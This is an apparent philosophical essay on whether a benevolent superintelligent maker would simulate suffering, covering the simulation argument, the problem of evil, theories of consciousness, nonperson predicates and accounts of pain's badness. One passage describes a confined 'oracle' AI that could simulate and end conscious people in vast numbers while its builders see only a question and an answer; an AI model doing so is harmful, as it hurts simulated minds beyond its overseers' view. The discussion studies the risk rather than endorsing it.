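# Would a benevolent superintelligence simulate pain, and would a world without pain be better?

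## The question and the ideas it rests on

A simulated world is an environment that a computer generates and runs. Familiar examples, such as video games and weather models, are not designed to have inhabitants. Philosophers have also considered worlds in which the computation produces the inhabitants' minds, so that they see, think and feel as people outside do. Such an inhabitant is a simulated person, and the world's maker is the agent that decides whether to run it and what it contains. A maker would decide things that no parent or ruler ever has, such as whether bodies can hurt and whether there are diseases. The ethics of those choices draws on the philosophy of mind, theories of what makes a life go well, and a much older debate about why a good God would allow evil.

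People often confuse two claims about the maker's choice. One is that a good agent would not create a world with suffering in it. David Pearce, who argues for abolishing suffering, defends a version of this claim on his website, HedWeb. The other is that a world without suffering would be bad because it would lack something people need to live well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a related worry in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he warned of a "false utopia", a state of affairs that looks desirable now but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

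The claims are logically separate. Someone who accepts only the first will want a good maker to build paradises, while someone who accepts only the second will want it to include some hardship. If both are true, a good maker probably creates no inhabited world at all, because it must not create worlds with suffering and worlds without suffering are bad. It is also consistent to reject both. A painless world might be excellent, and a good maker might still create a painful one, for example because the lives in it would be well worth living.

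If the second claim is true, it still removes much of the support for the first. The easiest complaint against a maker who includes plague is that it could have made the same world without plague, and more generally without anything bad. If a world with nothing bad in it would be worse, the general complaint fails, and the maker has a reason to include some suffering. That reason doesn't justify every kind of suffering, because even if people need setbacks to develop courage, it doesn't follow that they need bone cancer.

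### Ancestor simulations

The best-known case is the ancestor simulation, a simulation of a civilisation's own past detailed enough that its people may be conscious. The idea comes from Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), which relies on substrate-independence, the view that a mind depends on the right computational structure and could run on silicon as well as on nerve cells. Bostrom needs only a modest version of this view, in which copying a human brain's computations in fine enough detail, for instance at the level of individual synapses, would produce experience. He assumes this without arguing for it.

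Bostrom estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> operations. He multiplies 100 billion humans by 50 years each and by 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second for each brain. Simulating the surroundings adds comparatively little, since the computer has to fill in only what the inhabitants would notice. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. On Bostrom's figures, it could run all of human history in one second with less than a millionth of its capacity. His factors actually multiply to about ten times his total, but that would still be a tiny fraction of the computer's capacity.

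The argument itself is short. Let *f<sub>P</sub>* be the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach technological maturity, which Bostrom calls the "posthuman" stage. Let *f<sub>I</sub>* be the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations and can, and *N<sub>I</sub>* the average number that each of these runs. Then the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

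$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P\, f_I\, N_I}{f_P\, f_I\, N_I + 1}$$

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred survives to maturity, that one in a hundred of the survivors cares to run ancestor simulations, and that each of these runs a million. The product is 100, so 100 out of every 101 people with experiences like ours are simulated. Because *N<sub>I</sub>* could be enormous, the fraction stays low only if *f<sub>P</sub>* or *f<sub>I</sub>* is very close to zero. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

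1. Almost no civilisation at our level reaches maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisation runs ancestor simulations in any number.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, in which case we very probably are too.

The argument doesn't pick out which, and Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, still declines to put a figure on the last.

The second alternative requires nearly every advanced civilisation to abstain from running ancestor simulations, since a single interested one could run millions. Bostrom speculates that they might abstain because they all come to recognise an ethical prohibition, based on the suffering that simulations inflict on the people inside. He then gives two reasons to doubt this. First, he writes that it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral, since we tend to regard our own race's existence as having great ethical value.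 Second, a shared conviction would not be enough, because each civilisation would also need the means to stop members who ignored it.

The point about enforcement helps predict whether simulations will happen, but not whether a good maker would run one. The remark about the human race is relevant to that second question, though I think it is easy to overrate. People who consider humanity's existence valuable are usually comparing it with there being no humanity. A maker has more options than that, including humanity without smallpox. Parents know their child will sometimes be ill, but they have no healthier world to offer it, and a maker might. Still, the remark is enough to reject the quick inference from "this world would contain suffering" to "creating it would be wrong", because the same inference would make every human birth wrong.

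Rick Searle thinks Bostrom took the objection too lightly. In *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe*, a 2013 essay on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, he argues that any civilisation able to run ancestor simulations would almost certainly have escaped pain and death, and would be bringing both back. He compares such simulations to animal research, which under American rules must promise new information, have no adequate alternative, yield important knowledge and treat the animals humanely. He thinks ancestor simulations probably meet only the first condition. Someone who wants to see the Battle of Gettysburg doesn't need the wounded soldiers to feel pain. The comparison is good, but it doesn't support a complete ban. The rules forbid only *unnecessary* burdens on animals, so by analogy they would allow a simulation that causes pain if its purpose were important enough and its maker had no gentler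 way to achieve it.

### Pain and suffering

The standard definition of pain comes from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP). *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that accompanies actual or threatened tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. Pain can therefore occur without injury. The definition's notes distinguish pain from nociception, the nervous system activity that a harmful stimulus sets off. A patient under general anaesthetic can have nociception without pain. The notes add that pain usually serves an adaptive role, though it can also harm a person's functioning and well-being.

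Suffering is harder to define. The physician Eric Cassell defined it as severe distress at events that threaten to break a person apart (discussed in Svenaeus, 2026, *The importance of enworlded selfhood for understanding chronic pain-related suffering*). On his account, pain counts as suffering only if it is bad enough, or lasts long enough, to pose that threat. Some evidence suggests that ordinary speakers also distinguish the two. *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults* (2022) cites a finding by Body and colleagues that nearly one in five emergency patients who reported a high level of pain said they were not suffering.

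Cassell's definition of suffering awkwardly excludes infants and animals, because they have no life story to threaten. Stilwell and colleagues, whose work Svenaeus also describes, want to include them, and point to adults whose pain was so overwhelming that they stopped reflecting. One described being "just this ball of pain". It would be strange to deny that this patient was suffering because they had stopped thinking about the future.

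Suffering in the broad sense is any experience that is bad to undergo, including felt pain, grief, fear and despair. This sense works better for judging a maker than Cassell's narrower one, under which a maker could give everyone a daily toothache and still call the world free of suffering. A "painless world" here means one whose inhabitants never suffer at all, so they feel no terror and bereavement does not hurt them. Their bodies may still register damage, as long as this is not unpleasant.

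### What "benevolent" and "superintelligent" imply

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. He adds that it could also think better than we do about ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence. Whether it would act on its conclusions depends on the motives its designers give it.

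Bostrom (2012) later developed this into a general claim in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. One of his illustrations is a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. The thesis doesn't require morality to be subjective. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, a powerful planner might lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

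Heylighen (2026) disagrees, arguing in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that an intelligence without values would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities it had to consider. Pearce also disagrees, expecting greater intelligence to bring greater empathy because failing to understand what others feel is an intellectual failing too. Pearce may be right about the understanding, but a skilled torturer can know exactly what agony is like without minding that someone is in agony. We therefore have to assume that the maker is good, since we can't infer it from the maker's intelligence.

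A benevolent agent, as the term is used here, is moved by the good of everyone its choices affect, including those it creates. Bostrom warns that builders might give a superintelligence the goal of serving only themselves. Such a machine might run a million simulated epidemics to find its owners one vaccine. It would be loyal to them but not benevolent, because it would disregard the good of the people it simulated. A benevolent agent may still cause some pain, as dentists do for their patients' good, and two benevolent makers could disagree about whether preventing misery matters more than adding joy.

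A superintelligent maker could not use ignorance as an excuse. If it were replaying its own history, it would have the records, and Bostrom supposes that it could track the detailed states of every simulated brain. But if a world is new and complicated enough, running it may be the only way to find out what happens, so the maker might not foresee each particular disaster. It would still know that such disasters were likely, and it would see each one as it happened.

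The maker of a simulation would have less power than the God of traditional theology, who can do anything logically possible. Bostrom stresses that simulators would be natural beings bound by the laws of their own level of reality, neither strictly all-knowing nor all-powerful, and possibly finite. If the maker's computing power is finite, each world it runs uses capacity that another could have used, which limits how many people it can create. It is much less obvious that this limit could ever force the maker to let them suffer. Bostrom estimates that nearly all the computation would go into running the brains, and I know of no reason to think a contented brain needs more computation than a miserable one.

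### Responsibility and the problem of evil

A maker can be responsible for pain in three ways. It can cause pain deliberately, for example by making a plague break out on a chosen date. It can choose natural laws for some other reason and accept that they will produce plagues as a by-product. Or it can watch a particular child fall ill and not step in. Most people judge these differently, as when they blame a poisoner more than a passer-by who doesn't help.

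Much of that difference, however, comes from limits that a maker doesn't share. A passer-by may not notice the harm, or may be unable to stop it. Bostrom imagines simulators who can edit the brains of the people they simulate, or rewind the world a few seconds and run it again. He introduces these powers to explain how simulators would hide their mistakes, but they could also be used to stop a fever. The maker also chooses the physics. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, takes as the standard example the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which killed around 12,000 people through no human fault, because the ground followed physical laws. Facal argues that if the harm results from the laws themselves, the complaint should be directed at whoever designed them. Ancestor simulations blur the difference further, since a faithful copy of the fourteenth century includes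 the Black Death, and a maker who chooses to run that copy is also choosing the plague. Some difference remains, because a maker who wants stable laws is not aiming at pain, and constant rescues might defeat the purpose of the laws.

Theologians have long faced the same complaint about God, known as the problem of evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil* gives a compact version of the argument. If God exists, God is all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect. An all-powerful being could eliminate all evil, an all-knowing being would know about it, and a morally perfect being would want to eliminate it. But evil exists, so God does not. The argument is valid, so a believer has to reject a premise. Believers commonly reject the premise that a morally perfect being would want to eliminate all evil, because some evils may be logically necessary for goods that outweigh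 them, as danger may be for courage. An explanation of why a good and powerful creator would allow evil is called a theodicy. Natural evil, which is suffering not caused by human wrongdoing, such as the suffering from an earthquake, is especially hard to explain because human free will doesn't obviously account for it.

Most of this carries over to a finite maker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a similar argument applies to a deity well short of perfection, provided the deity knows of many evils and the argument concerns those it could have prevented. Facal adds that simulators would have nearly complete knowledge and control within their own simulation, so only their goodness is in doubt. A finite maker can excuse an evil as logically necessary, as God can, but it can also argue that preventing the evil would take too many resources. Theologians start from the evils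 of this world and ask whether a good creator could have made it, while anyone planning a simulation starts from the wish to be good and asks which evils, if any, to allow.

The total amount of suffering would not settle that, because it also matters who bears it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two cases, each with a billion units of natural evil. In the first, the evil is spread evenly over trillions of people whose lives are otherwise ecstatically happy, and according to the entry, it is hard to see a serious problem there. In the second, all of it falls on one innocent person, who suffers extraordinary lifelong pain.

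## First step: deciding whether the simulated people would feel anything

Both of those cases assume people who can suffer. But a simulated world could look just like either of them even if nobody in it felt anything, and then a simulated plague would harm nobody in it. So a good maker has to ask whether anyone would suffer from the plague before asking whether any reason could justify it.

The step from "nobody feels" to "nobody is harmed" relies on the view that a being's moral status depends on its capacity to suffer. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, call this view pathocentrism and describe it as the standard account. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that some other accounts give moral status to agents that have goals but no experiences. On those accounts, a maker might wrong an unfeeling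 plague victim by cutting the victim's projects short, though it still couldn't cause the victim any pain.

### Functionalism and its rivals

The substrate-independence that Bostrom assumes follows from functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts affect one another. For a functionalist, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that causes wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop. Facal distinguishes two versions of functionalism. In the reductive version, experience is just the processes in the brain. In the non-reductive version, which the philosopher David Chalmers defends, experience is something further, but it reliably accompanies the same organisation wherever that occurs. On both versions a faithful enough copy of a brain would feel, so the difference hardly matters to someone making a simulation.

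Chalmers supports this with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about their headaches. If experience depended on the material, it would fade or vanish during the replacement while the person sincerely reported that nothing was different. Chalmers finds this hard to believe. One reply is that no chip could do everything a neuron does. HedWeb's *Objections* leans towards this reply, arguing that carbon has a unique chemistry and that calling it a mere "substrate" assumes the point in dispute.

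Biological essentialists hold that only living things can be conscious, perhaps because experience needs certain proteins or a metabolism. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a physical system's parts constrain one another as a whole. Two machines could then give the same outputs for the same inputs even though only one was conscious. On this theory, an ordinary digital computer running a perfect brain simulation would have almost no experience, while a machine with brain-like wiring might have a lot.

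David Pearce doubts that digital minds could have unified experience. When someone looks at a cat, separate groups of neurons respond to its edges, colour and movement, yet the person sees one cat. How this happens is called the binding problem. Pearce gives his fullest argument in an interview with Vinding (2021), *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*. He assumes that everything real is physical and that physics could in principle derive every property of a complex system from its parts. A digital computer consists of separate elements in definite states. Even if each element had a tiny speck of experience, he argues, running a program would only change the elements in a certain order, and nothing in the physics would merge the specks into one mind. In philosophy, a zombie behaves like a conscious person but has no experience. Pearce concludes that a computer copying a tortured brain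 would be at most a "micro-experiential zombie", with specks of experience but no single mind to feel the torture.

But a brain also looks like a collection of separate parts, since gaps divide its neurons. Pearce admits this and conjectures that neurons enter joint quantum states, each of which is physically a single state. He told Vinding that this was a "crazy solution" but worth testing. Without something like it, his argument counts against brains as much as against computers. A functionalist can also reject the need for physical unity and say that an experience is unified when its parts are jointly available to memory, speech and action. Vinding stresses an odd consequence of this view, which is that lighthouses hundreds of kilometres apart could in principle share one mind if they flashed signals to each other in the right pattern.

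In a 2010 abstract on HedWeb, Pearce predicted that digital computers will never efficiently perform complex real-world tasks that require binding, and will never be interestingly conscious. The first part of that prediction now looks wrong. Driving requires keeping track of many moving objects at once, which is one of Pearce's own examples of what binding makes possible, and Fernandez and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI systems drove cars. He can call such achievements workarounds, as he did in the interview, but then it is hard to see what result would count against his prediction. This weakens one reason for thinking that brains have an ability computers lack, though it doesn't show that computers feel.

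The dispute was still open in 2026. In *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology* (Pearce, 2026), a talk for a conference on machine consciousness in Berkeley, Pearce repeated that a brain emulated on a digital computer would be a zombie. He told the audience to believe this only if experiments confirm his quantum conjecture, and said that the subject has no true experts yet. More capable AI hasn't settled the dispute, because neither side needs to treat clever behaviour as proof of experience. Bostrom doesn't assume that humanlike behaviour makes a program conscious, and HedWeb gives chess computers as an example of intelligence without feeling.

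If Pearce is right, a maker that wants a realistic history without the suffering can copy every brain in medieval Europe onto digital hardware, and nobody will feel the plague. But functionalism implies that a copy that screams because it works like a brain is also in pain. A maker that can't tell which theory is true needs a method that would be safe even if functionalism were true.

### Predicting behaviour without building minds

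The most direct method is to compute what people do without computing what goes on in their heads. Someone studying how fast the Black Death moved between ports needs to know how often ships sailed and how easily the disease spread. Present-day epidemic models work this way, and nobody worries that running them causes suffering. Facal suggests that simulators who needed knowledge from a world like ours could have made its inhabitants non-sentient.

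The question gets harder as the simulation gets more detailed. In *Nonperson Predicates*, a 2008 blog post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI searching for the most accurate model of the people around it. The model has to predict what they say and want, and explain why they talk about the mystery of consciousness. He argues that the most accurate model may be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. A good model of Yudkowsky would say it was Eliezer Yudkowsky if asked. A recording could give that answer too, but a model that can also answer unanticipated questions may have to reproduce much of the thinking behind the answers. For a functionalist, that thinking could be enough for experience.

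Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computation "mind crime". The physicist Markus Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, quotes a discussion of how an "oracle", an AI that its builders confine to answering questions, might commit it by accident. To answer a question about human psychology more accurately, the oracle might simulate people, and if they were conscious, it might kill them by ending the simulation. Working at computer speed, it could do this to trillions of people while its builders saw only a question and an answer.

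Even a benevolent maker could cause suffering by accident. Suppose it simulates a world before creating it, to check that a plague there won't be too terrible. If the simulation is accurate enough to show how each victim would suffer, the simulated victims may suffer too.

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a "nonperson predicate", a test to apply to a program before running it. *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines two possible results, "Don't know" and "Definitely not a person". The test may return "Don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a person. This is easier than explaining consciousness, since we can rule out a pocket calculator without knowing what makes a brain feel. Programmers already use similar one-sided checks. A strict type checker rejects some programs that would have run correctly so that it never accepts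 one with a certain kind of error.

A test that always returned "Don't know" would be safe but useless. The hard part is clearing programs complicated enough to model human beings well. Bogdan Butnaru, commenting on the idea, added that the test must not commit mind crime itself. If it works by running the program and watching how it behaves, it may create the person it was supposed to prevent. The test would have to inspect the code without running it, or run only fragments too simple to feel anything.

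The test's designers also need a view of what makes a mind. Designers who were certain of Pearce's theory would judge every digital program incapable of feeling, including exact copies of human brains. A cautious maker would want the test to return "Don't know" wherever any serious theory allows that a program might be conscious. That would probably rule out the most detailed simulated histories, including those that follow individual people's thoughts, and leave something closer to an epidemic model.

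### Making only some people conscious

Bostrom describes selective simulations, in which only a small group or one person has a full mind. The rest are "shadow-people", simulated in just enough detail that the conscious people notice nothing odd. A maker could spare conscious people the pain of the plague by giving it only to shadow-people.

The superintelligence would need shadow-people, who behave convincingly but feel nothing. Bostrom says it isn't obvious that they are possible, or clear how much less computation they would need than real people. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) consider two possibilities in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*. If consciousness takes a lot of computation and does nothing useful, simulations designed to save computation would mostly contain people who feel nothing. But consciousness might be a general side effect of computation, in which case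 the maker couldn't save any computation by leaving it out.

The risk that a shadow-person is actually conscious is greatest for those closest to a conscious inhabitant, because they need the most detailed models. A stranger across the market square can follow a short script, but a husband of thirty years has to remember old quarrels, misjudge his wife's moods in his own way and say something believable when their son falls ill.

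Conscious people who love shadow-people, who feel nothing, can still suffer when they die. If an unconscious child dies of plague, a conscious mother feels real grief even though the child never felt the fever. The maker could make the mourners shadow-people too, but after a plague kills a third of a town, nearly every survivor has someone to mourn. If the maker replaced everyone the plague would hurt, directly or through someone else, very few conscious people might be left.

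### Pain that nobody feels, and pain that never happened

Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent AI could simulate the past if it turned off people's experience during intense pain. Above some threshold of pain, a person would become a philosophical zombie, whose body would go on writhing and pleading without feeling anything. Afterwards the person would wake with a bleak, false memory of having felt the pain.

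Under functionalism, the maker can't switch off the person's experience while the brain's processes carry on as before, because the pain would continue too. The maker has to suspend those processes and have something else control the body, which must scream at the right moments and answer the surgeon's questions. The maker must also work out what the person would remember and write that into the brain before restarting it. During the operation, the maker is therefore back to predicting behaviour without building a mind, and the behaviour it must predict is intimate and strange.

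It is also hard to decide how bad an experience must be before the person is switched off. If only the worst agonies count, people still feel broken arms and toothache. If everything unpleasant counts, an unhappy person might be absent for most of their life. Grief is a particularly hard case because it can last for years and affect everything the person does. A torture victim switched off for an hour would still have the rest of their life, but a widow switched off until she recovered might miss five years while a stand-in lived in her place.

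Bostrom suggests that simulators could skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of the sort of experiences they would typically have had. He calls this a far-fetched solution to the problem of evil, since it would mean that there is no suffering and every memory of suffering is an illusion. He adds that nobody can seriously entertain this hypothesis while they are suffering. Anyone in pain can therefore reject it as an account of our own world, but this objection doesn't apply to a maker planning a new world, who could leave out the painful experiences.

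The maker would have to make the false past consistent. If a town remembers a plague, its survivors need compatible memories, and the churchyard needs graves. The simplest way to do this is to start the world the morning after the plague ends. Typical memories might be easy to supply, since the maker could assemble them from general knowledge of plagues. Accurate memories could be harder, because the maker may have to simulate a particular woman thinking on the third night of her fever to know what she would have thought.

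Facal makes two objections to implanted memories. The first is that people can bring painful feelings back almost at will by dwelling on past pain, so they would suffer somewhat in the present even if the past suffering was invented. How much this matters depends on the kind of suffering. The memory of a broken leg is much milder than the break, so implanting it still spares the person most of the pain. But so much of grief consists of remembering someone and knowing that they are gone that a man with false memories of a daughter who died of plague would grieve as much as if she had been real.

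Facal also objects that simulators have no clear reason to give people such memories. A historian might want them, because a society that remembers a plague builds hospitals and writes laws that it otherwise would not. But a benevolent maker would then be giving people false sorrow and lying to them about their own lives to make its history more accurate. If it needed only the hospitals, it could add them to the simulation without the memories.

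### Müller's argument that running a simulation harms nobody

The methods so far try to keep pain out of the simulation. Müller argues that in one kind of simulation the maker needn't bother, because running it makes no difference to anyone. He builds his theory on observers instead of a physical world. An observer, for him, is not an object but a state, which he represents as a finite string of 0s and 1s containing everything the observer remembers and perceives. Such states are abstract structures, like numbers, so no one can create or destroy them. The theory concerns the chance **P**(*y*|*x*) that an observer in state *x* will next find itself in state *y*. Müller postulates that these chances favour futures with short descriptions, given the present. Roughly,

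$$\mathbf{P}(y|x) \approx \frac{\sum_j 2^{-K(j)}\, m_j(x)\, m_j(y|x)}{\sum_j 2^{-K(j)}\, m_j(x)}$$

Each *m<sub>j</sub>* is a possible process that generates observer states, and *K*(*j*) is the length of the shortest description of *j*. A process counts for more if it is simple and if it accounts well for the observer's state so far. The formula does not depend on whether anybody has built a computer to run the process.

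Müller applies this to Alice, a simulated guinea pig who is happily eating cabbage but whom the program will soon move into a state of suffering. He considers a closed simulation, which receives only random bits from outside once it starts. While simulated Alice is still very simple, the program's behaviour doesn't determine what any observer will experience, so nobody feels the torture it shows. If the simulation runs long enough, its behaviour does come to match what an observer will experience, and Alice's chance of suffering is high. But that chance is high because the simulated world exists mathematically as a simple process, and it would be just as high if nobody had run the program, which only displays that world.

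Müller thinks an open simulation is different. If programmers keep intervening or talk to Alice, patterns from their world enter hers. The shortest account of her states then includes the programmers, and their choices affect what she is likely to feel, so torturing her becomes a real mind crime.

The argument is ingenious, but it helps a good maker much less than it seems to, partly because it applies to happiness as well as pain. If launching a closed hell harms nobody, then launching a closed heaven benefits nobody, because the happy observers' chances would have been the same without the launch. A maker that accepted this could stop worrying about the plague, but it would also have no reason to create the world for its inhabitants' sake.

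The argument would also apply to a universe that didn't run on a computer. Suppose a creator made a sealed universe of real atoms, governed by simple laws, and never touched it again. By the same reasoning, the creator would only be displaying a world, and people burning in it would have no grounds for complaint against the creator. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt the postulates.

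An ancestor simulation may not qualify as closed. Müller's argument applies only if the simulated world has a short description of its own. A copy of the fourteenth century starts with an enormous amount of information about real people and places, and the shortest way to describe that information may well be to describe the real world it came from. The exemption would also discourage kindness, because a maker that kept intervening to cure plague victims would become responsible for them, while one that only watched would remain exempt. Müller allows that a little intervention might still be compatible with the exemption, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

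Müller presents the theory as a proof of principle and says it makes no direct statements about consciousness. He hopes that successful predictions in physics would increase our trust in its stranger implications. That might be a sensible way to test a theory of physics, but it would be reckless to torture a million simulated people on that basis.

### Acting without knowing

A superintelligent maker might know whether simulated people would feel anything, but intelligence alone may not be enough to find out. Müller points out that observing a simulated mind, or asking it, can't settle whether it has an inner life. A benevolent maker may therefore have to act on an estimate of how likely the simulated people are to feel anything.

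Suppose it is considering a simulation with a million plague victims and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they are conscious. The expected number of sufferers is

$$0.1 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

By this reckoning, a plague that probably hurts nobody is as bad as one that certainly hurts 100,000 people. If the maker also gives Müller's argument an independent one-in-five chance of being right, the figure falls only to 80,000.

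The 10 per cent is the weakest part of the calculation because it is a judgement about which theory of mind is true, not a measured frequency. A maker that thought 1 per cent more reasonable would expect 10,000 sufferers, and one that leaned towards functionalism might expect 600,000. The differences are large enough to change the decision, and nobody has a good way to choose between these estimates.

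Multiplying the number of victims by the chance that they are conscious also turns an all-or-nothing risk into an average. If the victims all run on the same kind of program, probably either all of them are conscious or none are. The likely outcomes are then a 90 per cent chance that nobody suffers and a 10 per cent chance that a million do. Multiplying gives this gamble the same weight as 100,000 people certain to suffer. A maker especially anxious to avoid catastrophes would treat the gamble as worse.

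It also assumes that conscious victims would feel what human victims feel. HedWeb asks whether experience in a different medium would have the same texture as ours, and a simulated fever might feel duller or worse than a real one. The number of victims is also open to dispute. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person again, so running the identical plague ten times might or might not create ten times as many victims.

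Finally, the calculation leaves out the simulation's benefits. The 10 per cent chance that the inhabitants feel anything applies to their pleasures too, so if their lives would be good on balance, uncertainty reduces the expected good and the expected harm together. This uncertainty matters more when the benefits go to people outside the simulation. If running it would certainly spare 150,000 real people the same disease, a maker that only compared the expected number of victims would run it, accepting a one-in-ten chance of inflicting plague on a million people.

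The maker could also wrongly believe that its simulated people are conscious. Fernandez and colleagues judge it worse to wrongly deny that AI systems are conscious, because that could lead to suffering on an enormous scale, but the opposite error could take protection and resources from beings who do feel. A maker that filled its computers with painless paradises whose inhabitants felt nothing would have used all its resources without benefiting anyone.

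Still, a maker usually has options other than simulating the full plague or nothing. If an epidemic model that certainly feels nothing would answer the maker's question equally well, even a 1 per cent chance of real victims is reason enough to use that model. The chance of real victims makes the decision hard only when the maker wants something that requires minds, such as a world for people to live in.

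## Second step: choosing an account of what makes a life good or bad

If the people in a simulated world can feel, the maker also has to know which of their experiences are bad for them. A marathon runner at mile 22, a child dying of plague, and a widow who would refuse a pill that removes grief are all in pain, but only the child would obviously be better off without it. Philosophers disagree about why, because they disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Most of their answers are versions of hedonism, preference accounts or objective-list accounts.

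### Why pain is bad, on each account

Hedonists hold that a life goes well or badly only through its pleasant and unpleasant experiences. They think pain is bad because of how it feels. It can still be useful, as when the pain of a burn teaches a toddler to keep away from the stove, but on their view the toddler would have been better off learning the same lesson without pain.

Someone can accept this about pain without being a hedonist, by holding that other things are good or bad too. *But What Kind of Badness?* (Hookom, 2011) examines a strong form of the claim, which the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Irwin Goldstein defend. On their view, pain is always bad in itself, and everyone has some reason to reduce it, no matter whose it is. That would give any maker of a world a reason to keep pain out of it, though other reasons could outweigh that one. Hookom finds it more plausible that pain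 is bad for us only because we don't like it.

On a preference account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. This roughly implies that pain is bad when, and only when, the person wants it not to be happening. The account fits cases of asymbolia well, a condition in which people report pain but don't seem to mind it. Bramble's *Passé Pains* quotes a 1928 report by Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel on a woman with the condition. When the investigators pricked her palm, she smiled, said that it hurt, and held her hand out further. It is hard to believe that the pinprick was bad for her.

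Preference accounts have more trouble with ordinary pain. *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure* (LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield, 2023) summarises the philosopher Wayne Sumner's objection that an unmet desire is normally a lack. Someone who wants a holiday and doesn't get one lacks something good, whereas someone with a burnt hand has something bad. A defender can reply that people also have aversions, and that getting what you are averse to is a positive harm. But then the defender has to explain why an aversion to being burnt matters so much more than an aversion to brown wallpaper, and the obvious explanation is that being burnt is painful.

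On an objective-list account, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for us whether or not we enjoy or want them. The simplest version also lists things that are bad for us, and includes pain without explaining why it is bad. Perfectionists try to explain this. They hold that a life goes well when the person develops and uses the capacities of their kind, which suggests that pain is bad because something has gone wrong with the body. Sumner objects that a burnt hand that hurts is working as it should. Fletcher (2022), in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, considers a more sophisticated version of perfectionism and concludes that it also leaves some bad pains unexplained.

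Objective-list accounts leave the most room for pain to be good for someone. *Why is Pain Bad?* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that a person's moral anxiety over their mother's Alzheimer's disease is good for them, although it is unpleasant. It also argues that the pain of compulsive skin picking harms people even if they sincerely cherish it. The second example is weaker because the harm may come from the damage to the skin rather than the pain.

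*The badness of pain* (Bradford 2020) proposes a compromise, in which pain is bad because of how it feels unless the person has the right sort of attitude towards it. On this view, someone who relishes a very hot curry or a freezing lake enjoys the unpleasantness itself, and that cancels its badness. Bramble objects that if welcoming a pain now can cancel its badness, it is unclear why welcoming it next year couldn't do the same, yet nobody can make last year's agony harmless by ceasing to mind it. The objection is important for a maker, which might be tempted to excuse a plague because the survivors are later grateful for what it taught them. Even if their gratitude is sincere and the plague did teach them something, it was still as bad at the time as it seemed.

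Bramble's own proposal is that a pain stops being bad in itself once it is "just more of the same". A person is harmed by having had some pain of a given kind in their life, and exact repetitions add nothing to that harm, though they can still do harm by causing despair or spoiling pleasures. This explains why frequent flyers don't mind turbulence. But a maker could put someone through the same hour of agony a thousand times, wiping their memory after each hour so that despair never built up. Bramble's view implies that the last 999 hours would do the person no further harm in themselves, which very few people will believe.

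### The view that pain is not bad in itself

LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield go further. They accept that pain hurts and that particular pains can be terrible for people, but they deny that pain is ever bad in itself. By their definition, whatever is bad in itself must be bad in every circumstance. They give examples of pain that doesn't seem bad at all, such as grief for someone you loved, the burn of chilli, and the misery of a hard climb. They conclude that if pain is bad in only some circumstances, its value must come from the circumstances.

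They add an evolutionary explanation of why nearly everyone thinks otherwise. Pain evolved as an alarm that usually goes off when something is harming the body, so people came to confuse the alarm with the harm. On this view, an unpleasant experience is good or bad because of its effects. The sting of a vaccination is not bad for the child, nor is excruciating withdrawal bad for someone it frees from opioids.

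They also use an argument from Bradford against the view that enjoyable pain is bad but outweighed by pleasure. On that view, a hotter chilli would cause more pain and so should make the meal worse, but people who like chilli often prefer the hotter one. This isn't decisive, since the pleasure might grow faster than the pain, at least up to a point.

The examples are good evidence that some pains aren't bad in themselves, but much weaker evidence that no pain is bad in itself. Someone could give up the claim about all pain and still hold, for instance, that agony is bad in itself when the person hates it. Fletcher allows that athletic pains may not be bad for the athlete, but thinks that if anything about value is certain, it is that some pains are bad in themselves. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* goes further and argues that we observe the badness directly whenever we are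 in pain. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield would answer that we observe only unpleasantness and infer the badness.

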